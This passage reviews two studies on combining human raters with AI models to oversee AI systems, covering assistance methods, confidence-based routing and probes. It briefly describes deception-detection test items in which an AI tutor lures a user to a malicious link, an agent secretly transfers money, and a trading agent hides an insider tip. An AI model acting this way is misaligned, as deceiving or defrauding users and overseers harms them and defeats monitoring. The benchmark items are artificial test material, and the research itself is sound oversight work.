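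Whether a suggestion helped also depended on how easy it was to check. On QuALITY, suggestions gave raters something specific to look for in a long story, and the majority's score rose from 6 to 9 out of 16. On FACTS Search, the majority's score fell from 9 to 6 out of 20, as raters sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion instead of doing the search themselves. Raters also seemed to favour the first suggestion, and on BIG-Bench and GPQA they often missed a right answer that came second.

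Adding routing didn't make the suggestions more useful. With the threshold-plus-comparison rule, combining the AI with unassisted people gave 51 right answers out of 122, and combining it with assisted people gave 50. Xu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which every combination with routing was significantly better than the AI alone. But that model's results are hard to reconcile with the measured accuracies, because it showed almost no difference between the AI and single unassisted raters, who were 9 points apart. There were no significant differences in a version that used majority votes.

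### Splitting a question into subtasks

The second form of assistance, subtask delegation, gives people only the parts of a question that the AI is unsure about. Suppose the question is who was US president when the first concert hall by Ilse Norden, the invented architect from earlier, opened. GPT-5-mini splits the question, answers each part and states its confidence:

| Subtask | AI's answer | Confidence | Rater's answer |
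|---|---|---|---|
| Which was Norden's first concert hall? | The one in Bergen | 0.93 | Not required |
| When did it open? | 1962 | 0.55 | 1959 |
| Who was US president that year? | Kennedy | 0.97 | Not required |

The second confidence is below 0.8, so the interface prompts the rater for an answer. The rater searches and enters 1959. GPT-5-mini then combines the answers into a final one, which should be Eisenhower. If it doesn't update the third answer to match the new date, the final answer will wrongly be Kennedy.

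Xu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what raters saw. When they discuss over-reliance, they write that raters answered subtasks without seeing the AI's answers. But they write in both their description of the method and the appendix on the interface that each subtask displayed the AI's answer. A screenshot caption supports this, so raters almost certainly saw the answers. Raters also saw a confidence indicator and could comment on or override subtasks that the AI had answered confidently.

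Items had about nine subtasks on average, and 20% of these went to people. Delegation made people slightly less accurate overall, with single raters right 26.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% without help. The table shows how many items each majority vote got right.

| Dataset | Items | People alone | Two suggestions | Subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
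| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden Agenda | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| SHADE-Arena | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Web of Lies | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

FACTS Search is the best case for delegation. Its questions often chain several facts together, and people answered almost half of the subtasks. Delegation got only two more items right than people alone and five more than the AI alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, delegation turned two very specialised questions, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata, into searches that a lay person could attempt. Top-2 assistance also got two items right on this dataset.

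The largest gain is on QuALITY, from 6 right answers to 10, but it has little to do with sharing work. People received only 0.5% of the subtasks. GPT-5-mini did the rest, and it also gets 10 right when working alone.

On GPQA, the score fell from 6 to 1. Many of these questions require a chemist to satisfy several constraints at once, which isn't possible in separate subtasks. For some questions, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.90, so none went to the rater, and the final answer was still wrong. The unassisted score may also be inflated, because the right answer was always the first option. Xu and colleagues found that raters chose the first option more often on GPQA than elsewhere (38% compared with 21%). They attribute this to a bias towards that position, but it could equally mean that raters knew some of the answers.

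### How splitting lost the question about deception

Delegation produced wrong answers on all 17 deception items. The paper's introduction reports this 0% accuracy as "+0pp", which suggests no change. Accuracy was 57 percentage points lower than with people alone on Hidden Agenda, 17 points lower on SHADE-Arena and 100 points lower on Web of Lies.

This happened because GPT-5-mini split up the subject of each conversation instead of the question about it. In one Hidden Agenda transcript, an AI tutor talks about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks about topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In a SHADE-Arena transcript, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered them all with high confidence. None of the subtasks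 for either transcript was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

The confidence threshold couldn't catch this mistake because it measures whether the model can answer the subtasks, not whether they are the right ones. The gardening questions were easy, so there was no reason to involve the rater. People received only 4% of subtasks on Hidden Agenda and 2.3% on SHADE-Arena. On Web of Lies, the model did check the false claim, but the questions people received were about sources and possible motives rather than whether the assistant was lying.

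Fact-checking pipelines mostly avoid this problem because the question for every claim is whether it is true. Deception often depends on how an action relates to the user's instructions, so the subtasks have to include that relation. For the secret payment, useful subtasks would be "Did the user authorise this account?" and "Did the agent disclose the transfer?" Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to ask whether the assistant's behaviour in each part of a conversation fits its stated goal, or showing raters the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. Shi and colleagues later revised the method so that the model states the overall objective and explains how each subtask serves it.

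The failure on deception also distorts the comparison between the two forms of assistance. Xu and colleagues report that delegation, unlike suggested answers, didn't help more where the AI was right, and they attribute this to raters not seeing the AI's answers. But the AI alone was right on 14 of the 17 deception items, so delegation's failure there lowered its score mainly on items where the AI was right. Without those 17 items, the published counts give these accuracies for single raters:

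| | People alone | Two suggestions | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (32 items) | 37.5% | 59.4% | 51.6% |
| AI wrong (73 items) | 19.2% | 21.9% | 21.4% |

Outside deception detection, delegation raised accuracy by 14 points where the AI was right but by only 2 where the AI was wrong. Suggested answers showed the same pattern.

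## Eight safety-related datasets and the limits of routing

Several of Xu's collaborators then worked with Shi and colleagues on a larger study, whose tasks are closer to overseeing AI systems. People were nearly as accurate as the AI on these tasks, so routing had a better chance of helping, but the gain was still very small.

### Choosing tasks that AI models often get wrong

The 3,957 items cover six domains:

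| Dataset | Domain | What the judge decides | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Factual | Which of four statements about a culture are true | 1,227 |
| Attune | Alignment and values | Which of two chatbot replies a user preferred | 800 |
| SafeAgentBench | Unsafe agent actions | Whether a household robot should carry out a task | 640 |
| Liar's Bench | Deception | Whether an AI's last message is deceptive | 464 |
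| BBEH-Safety | Reasoning | Logic puzzles, humour, ambiguous pronouns | 300 |
| FACTS Search | Factual | Questions that need searching | 300 |
| Difference Awareness | Bias and fairness | When law or medicine treats groups differently | 120 |
| SHADE-Arena | Deception | Whether an AI agent is sabotaging its task | 106 |

Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty benchmarks, looking for realistic, safety-relevant tasks with reliable labels. They excluded any benchmark where a screening model was right on 70% or more of a sample, and this was the most common reason for exclusion. For example, the model scored 95.8% on a test of finding backdoors in code.

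This selection raises the measured opportunity, because people can't correct more errors than the AI makes. On the backdoor test, opportunity could be at most 4.2%. The study's figures therefore apply to tasks on which AI models often fail, and opportunity may not be the same in other monitoring jobs. Even selected tasks can soon become too easy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models in the main comparisons, scored above 70% on the test items of four of the eight datasets.

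For each item, three raters judged alone, three saw candidate answers from an AI, and three worked through subtasks. In total, 416 people on Prolific made 35,613 judgements. The most common answer among the three raters in each group counted as the human answer.

Six datasets supplied 794 items for fitting thresholds and rescaling confidence scores. CulturalBench and SHADE-Arena supplied none, so they test whether a router works on kinds of task it wasn't fitted to.

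### Where people could correct the AI

Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so an oracle router would reach 78.0%. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash, the other model, were similar. Only the people were right on 13.2% of items and only Gemini on 14.2%, which gives a ceiling of 76.6%.

Many of the disagreements follow a pattern. In the trading reports below, an AI agent tells its manager why it bought shares after receiving an insider tip.

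| | Only people right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|
| Honest trading reports (Liar's Bench) | 31 | 2 |
| Deceptive trading reports (Liar's Bench) | 0 | 4 |
| Unsafe robot tasks with detailed instructions | 48 | 2 |
| Safe robot tasks with detailed instructions | 1 | 15 |
| CulturalBench, Sonnet marks several statements true | 96 | 23 |
| CulturalBench, Sonnet marks exactly one true | 20 | 133 |
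| Attune, nearly identical replies | 42 | 25 |
| Attune, other replies | 28 | 75 |

Some of these patterns reflect different levels of caution. People refused more of both the safe and unsafe robot tasks than Sonnet did, while Sonnet was more likely than people were to call a trading report deceptive.

On CulturalBench, using the human answer whenever Sonnet marks several statements true would correct 96 errors and introduce 23, a gain of 6 points. But the rule would mostly exploit how the benchmark was built, since 93% of the questions have exactly one true statement.

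The oracle ceiling also includes lucky guesses. If two judges each toss a coin on yes-or-no questions, an oracle choosing between them would average 75%, but a real router would average no more than 50%. On the test items of Attune and Liar's Bench, neither people nor Sonnet did significantly better than a coin toss, yet these two datasets account for about a third of the opportunity. Not all of that is luck, since the split on honest trading reports is far too one-sided to come from guessing. On Attune, though, raters didn't see the earlier conversation that the original users had seen, so they may often have been guessing.

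### Is a person more useful than a second AI?

Errors were less correlated between people and a model (0.41) than between Sonnet and Gemini (0.60). On the test items, an oracle choosing between people and one of the models would reach 78.1–79.1%, compared with 74.9% if it chose between the two models. People were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

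A correlation of 0.60 between leading models is not unusual. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.56 and 0.60 on two datasets for three models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones on the first dataset. The tasks differ, so the 0.07 isn't directly comparable with the 0.41 for people, but it shows that a weaker AI can also make different mistakes from a leading model.

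Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied a person who makes numerical forecasts and doesn't know how good the AI's forecasts are. The person can combine the two with a guaranteed gain only if

γ < δ × h,

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between their errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and h is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. If δ is 0.5 and h is 0.2, γ has to be below 0.1. For a more accurate person with an h of 0.1, it has to be below 0.05. The better the person, the less error they can afford to share with the AI.

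Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and AI errors had a correlation of 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social-science experiments. Telling the AI to reason against the obvious answer lowered these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. On the experiments, this made the AI's own forecasts worse but slightly improved the combined human and AI forecasts, so the most accurate AI isn't necessarily the best partner for a person.

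### Three candidates and revised subtasks

Shi and colleagues revised both forms of assistance from the earlier study. In the first, Sonnet proposes up to three answers with a short reason for each. Raters see the answers in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, so only the reasons can indicate which answer Sonnet ranked first.

The other form, iterative subtask delegation, used Gemini. It is meant to prevent the earlier failure in which a model asked about gardening instead of deception:

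1. Gemini states the overall objective, splits the task into subtasks and explains how each serves the objective.
2. It answers each subtask several times and uses the share of matching answers as its confidence.
3. Raters see the high-confidence answers as suggestions they can edit, and they answer the remaining subtasks themselves.
4. Gemini splits unresolved subtasks further or combines the answers into a final response, which the rater reviews.

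The table gives the accuracy of the human vote. The two rows without help differ only in which model's errors divide the items.

| | All items | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, items divided by Sonnet's errors | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Three candidates from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| No help, items divided by Gemini's errors | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

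Average accuracy moved by at most 2 points, but people corrected far fewer AI errors. Of Sonnet's roughly 1,370 errors, people working alone corrected about 500, and people who saw its candidates corrected about 280. The oracle ceiling therefore fell from 78.0% to about 72%. With subtasks from Gemini, it fell from 76.6% to about 71%.

Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. On detailed plans that a robot should refuse, people were right 89.7% of the time when working alone, 81.2% with candidates and 84.9% with subtasks. Both forms of help made them more accurate on safe plans.

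Listing the right answer as an alternative rarely led raters to choose it. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one, raters who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune, which is worse than a coin toss. Since raters couldn't see the ranking, Sonnet's reasons probably swayed them. They might have made some of these mistakes anyway, because people working alone were right on only about 28% of the Liar's Bench test items that Sonnet got wrong.

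In one of these conversations, an AI assistant gives an answer about eating disorders that assumes the user is male, then claims to have no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive. Sonnet ranked "not deceptive" first, with 95% confidence, because the claim was literally true. Two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates agreed with its first choice.

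With subtasks, raters had little left to answer. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, leaving none for the rater to answer from scratch in 86.5% of sessions. Some subtasks also showed raters a verdict. On one Attune item, Gemini had already answered "Which option is better overall?" Other subtasks misled raters. Three raters trying to identify a Danish film director each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and reached a different wrong answer, although Gemini answered the question correctly on its own.

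The size of these effects is uncertain because the comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected data for the three conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random. Some groups were also small. Eleven people made all 1,920 unassisted judgements on SafeAgentBench, so a few unusually careful raters could have produced much of the difference on unsafe plans.

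The two forms of help also came from different models, so the study can't show whether candidates or subtasks work better. Neither assistant could search the web, although the models used as the AI comparison could on FACTS Search and CulturalBench. The lack of search probably explains why the three candidates lowered human accuracy on FACTS Search by 26.3 points. Raters may have accepted guesses Sonnet made without searching instead of looking up the answer. On Difference Awareness, however, both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

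Shi and colleagues corrected two errors in the data that would have distorted the comparison further. On FACTS, older ratings had given the unassisted condition more than seven votes per question, compared with about three in the other conditions, and larger groups vote more accurately. On CulturalBench, the program that read the answers had discarded 25.8% of unassisted ratings because of their format, but only 0.08% of those with subtasks. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks there. The researchers haven't released the ratings, so others can't check for more errors.

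### Testing 260 routing configurations

Shi and colleagues tested three routing rules. Two, comparison alone and a single threshold, were also in the earlier study. The third, a prediction rule, uses both confidence scores to estimate how likely each source is to be right, then picks the one more likely to be right. They tried these rules with several measures of AI confidence, several ways of rescaling it, and raters with and without help, which gave 260 configurations across the datasets.

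Even when Shi and colleagues used the test results to pick the best rule for each configuration, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. This comparison is demanding because the better source changes between datasets. On the test items, unassisted people were about 1 point better than Gemini on SafeAgentBench but almost 35 points worse on Difference Awareness. A router that doesn't recognise such differences loses accuracy, and its gains on individual items must first make up that loss.

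Routing was slightly more accurate than the AI alone over all test items. The prediction rule, applied to Sonnet and unassisted people, raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%, a gain of about 30 of 3,163 items. About 18 of these came from CulturalBench and about 12 from FACTS Search, while small gains and losses on the other datasets cancelled out. The CulturalBench result is encouraging because the rule was fitted without that dataset. But SHADE-Arena, the other dataset left out of fitting, gained only one item. An oracle would have raised overall accuracy by 12 percentage points.

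The prediction rule also needs a human answer to every item. At three ratings per item, it used nearly 9,500 ratings, or more than 300 for each additional right answer. The threshold rule sent only 9.6% of items to people and used roughly 40 ratings for each additional right answer. Its gain of about 0.7 points could be due to chance.

Rescaling made the confidence scores look better calibrated than they were on any one task. It reduced expected calibration error to 0.04–0.09 over the pooled datasets, but the error within individual datasets stayed at 0.14–0.18. Scores can be too high on hard datasets and too low on easy ones, and pooling the datasets cancels these errors.

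Discrimination, which matters more for routing, was moderate, with an AUROC of 0.73 for one model's stated confidence. But people didn't always do better than the AI on the items where it was less certain. When at most three of Sonnet's five answers to a CulturalBench question agreed, people were right in 33 of their disagreements with Sonnet, and Sonnet was right in 17. On BBEH-Safety questions with the same low agreement, Sonnet was right in 17 disagreements and people were right in 11.

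Confident errors were also a problem. On 39 unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. A router that measures confidence by agreement among Sonnet's answers therefore had no basis for choosing the human answer.

### Signals from inside the model

A language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may reveal doubts that its answers don't. Outside researchers can't usually read them in leading commercial models, so Shi and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They compared four methods:

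- A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at the end of the answer and converts it into a probability that the answer is right.
- Confidence LoRA is the add-on mentioned earlier, a small set of trainable weights. It reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts whether the answer is right.
- SWAG-LoRA samples many versions of such added weights. If their predictions differ, confidence is low.
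- An oracle-trained probe reads only the question and predicts whether to use the person or the AI. Its training data records which of them was right on each item.

The first three supply a confidence score, and the router uses whichever source is more confident. The accuracies below combine the published results for the eight datasets.

| | Accuracy on 3,147 test items | Datasets with no scores |
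|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 52.6% | – |
| Unassisted people | 64.6% | – |
| SWAG-LoRA | 56.1% | BBEH-Safety, FACTS Search |
| Linear probe | 61.1% | CulturalBench |
| Confidence LoRA | 64.2% | None, but 40% of SHADE-Arena missing |
| Oracle-trained probe | 65.0% | None |
| Oracle router | 75.1% | – |

The table is not a fair ranking of the methods, because the router used Qwen's answer wherever a score was missing. This especially hurt SWAG-LoRA's results on FACTS Search, where Qwen was right only 7.9% of the time.

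People were so much better than Qwen that the most accurate routers sent nearly every item to people. The oracle-trained probe sent people 95.8% of items, which produced 13 more correct answers than people alone. It found one useful division of labour, giving Qwen 34 of 54 logic puzzles about who is telling the truth and people every question about pronouns. Because the probe uses only the question, it can route an item before anyone answers, but here that would have reduced the human work by only about 4%. Routing this early may also lose information. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of models that run on local devices, found that activations after an answer predict its correctness better than activations before it.

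Confidence LoRA was better at detecting Qwen's errors than at routing. Across five datasets from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, its AUROC averaged 0.73, compared with 0.70 for checking whether five answers agree. That difference could be due to chance, but Confidence LoRA needs only one answer, so it uses about a fifth as much compute. A hypothetical signal based on whether Qwen's other four answers to the same question were correct would reach 0.86.

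Confidence LoRA was trained on 348 answered items with known labels. It also depended on Qwen's written reasoning, and its AUROC fell by 0.14 without that reasoning. A router needs to predict whether a person would be right as well as whether the model would be. Shi and colleagues trained a similar add-on to make the prediction about people, but its AUROC was only 0.61.

### Routing by the content of the question

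A router can also assign questions by what they are about instead of by confidence. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a list of patterns from the earlier study and had it send each question to people or to the AI, with the AI as the default. The questions meant for people included those that a chain of web searches could answer and conversations in which an assistant manipulates someone. GPT-5.4-mini also supplied the AI answers.

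This method needs no training and can route an item before anyone answers it, but it averaged 1.1 points below the AI alone and 15 points below the oracle. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt didn't help. The router beat the AI by about 5 points on Liar's Bench, where people alone did even better, but scored about 7 points below the AI on CulturalBench.

Some of the rules routed questions badly. Without worked examples, the router sent people 98% of the FACTS Search questions because web searches could answer them, although the AI was more accurate than people on this dataset in both studies. The categories were also ambiguous. Adding examples changed the router's choice on 20 of the 54 truth-teller puzzles. The router could classify the same work as following a fixed procedure, which sent the puzzle to people, or as formal reasoning, which sent it to the AI.

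The content router caught 191 of Sonnet's errors that routing by agreement missed, while routing by agreement caught only 26 that the content router missed. But the content router also replaced more of Sonnet's right answers with wrong human ones. Both methods missed the same 59% or so of the corrections people could have made on SafeAgentBench, Liar's Bench and SHADE-Arena, but only 3–4% on the other five datasets. The instructions may explain part of this, since they directed the router to send most transcripts of suspicious agents to the AI.

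### Routing answers from assisted raters

Shi and colleagues' router lost most of the benefits of assistance and kept the harms, when the reverse could have made assistance worthwhile. It combined single raters' answers with the AI's by choosing the more confident source. It already used the AI's answer on 60–70% of items, so it gained little when assistance made raters more accurate where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, combined accuracy was 7.2 points lower with three candidates than with unassisted raters. With subtasks it was 1.7 points lower, which could be chance.

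Subtasks also made raters more confident, so the router used their answers more often. Combining the AI with these raters was 0.5 points less accurate than combining it with unassisted raters, though the margin of error includes a small gain.

As one remedy, Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for their own judgement before showing them any advice. The router would then have both an answer that the AI hadn't influenced and the rater's revised one. They also recommend testing assistance on items where the AI is confidently wrong, because a router that relies on AI confidence would never send those items to people.
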